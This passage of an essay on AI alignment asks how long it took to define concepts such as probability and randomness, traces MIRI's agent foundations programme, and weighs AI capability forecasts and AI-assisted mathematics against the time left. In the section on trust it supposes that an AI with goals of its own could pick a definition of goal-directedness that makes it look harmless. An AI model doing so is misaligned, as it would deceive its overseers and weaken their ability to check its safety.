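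Many of the start and end dates are debatable. Abraham de Moivre had defined probability as a ratio of cases by 1718, and counting from then gives 215 years instead of 33. For causation, counting from Suppes's definition of 1970 gives 25 years instead of 256. If Cauchy's textbook of 1821 was already precise enough, limits took 51 fewer years. A follower of Schnorr would say the search for a definition of randomness isn't over.

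The table also has survivorship bias, because it leaves out searches that are still going on, such as the search for a definition of knowledge. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* warns that records of mathematical problems may have the same bias. So the true waiting times for concepts are probably longer than those in the table.

### Agency on the same scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory of expected utility in 1944, 82 years ago, and MIRI published its research agenda in 2014, 12 years ago. Agency has already taken longer than the median success if we count from first use in 1944, but if we count from the start of the search in 2014, the median wait would end in 2047. People can therefore call the field a failure or call it young by choosing the start date that suits their view.

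The later date seems fairer, because von Neumann and Morgenstern were not trying to work out which systems are agents. But it is generous, since Hutter published AIXI 14 years before MIRI's agenda.

### What became of MIRI's programme

The agenda *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argues for starting on the theory early, even if AI smarter than people is probably decades away, because a safe system needs more theory than an unsafe one. If the theory is left until later, the paper warns, developers might build powerful AI long before they have the tools to use it safely.

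Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for only about four years. By its own account, MIRI made the work its priority in 2013 and in 2017 moved to research that relied more on engineering. MIRI explained in 2018 that researchers on the newer projects were building software to test their intuitions and looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this newer push had "largely failed", meaning that he and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. His verdict did not cover agent foundations, which MIRI continued to support on a smaller scale.

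In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication first. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and they had found that the public took warnings about extinction more seriously than they expected. MIRI then closed its agent foundations team. Demski, who lost a job there, reported the closure in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). That December, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had "gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

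Soares, who had made the argument from precedent most fully, no longer wanted people to attempt the task with their current intelligence. He and Yudkowsky thought that people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to those who became smarter. Others judge the earlier work more favorably. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee said, as a personal opinion, that the agent foundations team had produced a lot of good research and that many of its ideas had become foundational to how people in AI discuss agency.

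MIRI retreated after four years, less time than any of the searches in the table took, so its retreat is weak evidence that a theory of agency is impossible. It is better evidence about timing, because people who knew the work well concluded that AI was advancing faster than their understanding of it.

### How much time is left?

The time horizon of the leading AI models, meaning the length of task they can manage, doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). By November 2026 it was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, had already found growth of about that speed and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November.

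The predicted dates have also moved earlier. In autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll about when artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, would arrive. Their median answer was nine years, or 2032. The forecast from early 2026 gave a median of three years, or 2029.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and says that by a naive extrapolation AI could be improving itself without human help in less than a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also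 expects AI to take over AI research sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow what happens next. These forecasts concern different events, and all of them could be wrong.

If the search for a theory of agency began in 2014 and has to succeed by 2032, the latest of these dates, it has 18 years, of which 12 have passed. The searches for temperature and computability each took less than 12 years, so the search for agency has already taken longer. The other five each took more than 18 years, though information took only 20. Five cases are too few to estimate a probability, but they give no reason to expect a theory by 2032 unless such work is faster now than it used to be.

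### Where AI saves time

Making agency precise might go faster, because AI systems can now do much of the mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

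But these problems were already precise. The Riemann hypothesis is about the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

where s is a complex number. The sum converges only if the real part of s is greater than 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to every other s except 1 itself. The hypothesis is that, apart from s = −2, −4, −6 and so on, ζ(s) equals 0 only where the real part of s is 1/2. Nobody had to decide what any of this meant, so a computer could check the proof line by line. It originally ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for such checks, and Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, reports.

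A computer can check a theorem about a proposed definition of agency in the same way, but it can't check whether the definition is a good explicatum.

AI could shorten the time it takes to discover that a definition doesn't work. Popper proposed his definition of closeness to the truth in 1963, and Tichý and Miller refuted it eleven years later with a very short argument. Ville published his objection to von Mises's collectives twenty years after von Mises proposed them, and those years are a large part of the 47 it took to define randomness. Fifteen years after AIXI was proposed, Leike and Hutter showed that one of its main claims to optimality holds for every policy. An AI that can settle famous conjectures could probably have found each of these arguments within days.

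The total time saved depends on how much of the work AI can do. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) describes being about 50 per cent more productive with AI. It often does in minutes what used to take hours, but the overall gain is smaller because AI is still bad at some other steps, such as thinking of theorems worth proving and reorganising the results to make them clear. Someone who is 50 per cent more productive finishes a piece of work in two-thirds of the time. If the same were true of the search for a theory of agency, the 21 years left until 2047 would shrink to 14, and the median wait would end in 2040.

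### Can AI propose the definition?

AI would save far more time if it could find the right concepts. There seems to be no clear case yet of researchers adopting an AI system's exact definition of a vague concept. In the nearest examples, AI has found new uses for concepts that people had invented. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart" both use a favourite trick of his, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics.

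METR's November tests asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, a task closer to explication. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone who designs an evaluation has to turn a vague ability into something measurable, so the result on designing evaluations is probably the most relevant evidence available. These weaknesses may not last long, since only a few years ago people mocked the leading models for failing to multiply reliably.

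Matching exact statements to vague ones is also a problem within mathematics. OpenAI's release covered 372 problems, and 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal versions of the problems matched the originals. Checking that match is a small-scale case of applying Carnap's criterion of similarity. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, points to cases where a formal version differs from the English text in ways readers may miss, but sees no reason why AI models can't learn to check this themselves. Litt may well be right about mathematics, where the English is nearly exact to begin with, but people disagree about what a definition of agency should match.

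Proofs may also become a worse guide to which definitions are good. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao 2026) contains a declaration by 25 Fields Medallists, who wrote that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real aim, conceptual understanding, and that some ideas take decades or even centuries to become widely used tools. Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness is a proxy of the same kind. While theorems were hard to prove, a definition that led to many of them had probably captured something important. If AI can prove hundreds of theorems about almost any definition, a large number of theorems is much weaker evidence of this. Tao (2026) similarly noted that anyone can invent unlimited open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of π, but hardly any of them teach us anything.

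In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the medallists. Nguyen writes that what counts as understanding has always changed, and that groups of mathematicians can interpret what an AI produces, as they already do with human proofs too long for any one person to absorb. This is a reasonable answer if people have time to interpret the output, but researchers on agency may not have that time.

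Trust is also a problem. Soares and Fallenstein chose their topics because they thought people could not safely hand them over to AI. They argued that people could ask an AI to develop better approximations of ideal probabilistic reasoning, but that it would be much harder to ask for "good ways to revise how confident you are" before anybody understood probability. People can trust a checked proof no matter who wrote it, but an AI with goals of its own could choose a definition of goal-directedness that made it seem harmless.

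### A partial theory, or more time

Researchers may not need to wait for a complete theory. Hartley's formula for information came 20 years before Shannon's, and insurers calculated with probabilities long before Kolmogorov's axioms. Partial results on agency have also arrived quickly. Kenton and colleagues used their definition to correct a mistaken safety analysis eight years after MIRI published its agenda.

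Soares and Fallenstein did not think researchers had to solve everything in advance. They thought people could study what problem a system is meant to solve in 2014, but could not understand why a particular system would solve it until such systems existed. But a partial definition is more useful for exposing a mistake than for showing that no mistakes remain. Hartley's formula was adequate for comparing telegraph codes but would have misled anyone who relied on it for a noisy line.

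The other possibility is to slow AI down. MIRI (2024), in its *April 2024 Newsletter*, puts more hope in agreements between governments to halt the development of the most advanced AI "for a very long time" than in solving alignment at the present pace. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wants mathematicians and computer scientists to press companies to pace AI progress and work on alignment.

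The historical record suggests that a short delay would not be long enough to produce a full theory. A two-year pause would not have covered any of the seven searches in the table, and a 20-year pause would have covered three. MIRI's proposal fits this record better than a fixed term would, because under it the halt would last until people understand the problem far better than they do now. Researchers could spend the time studying existing AI systems, but somebody would have to pay them, and MIRI has closed its own team.
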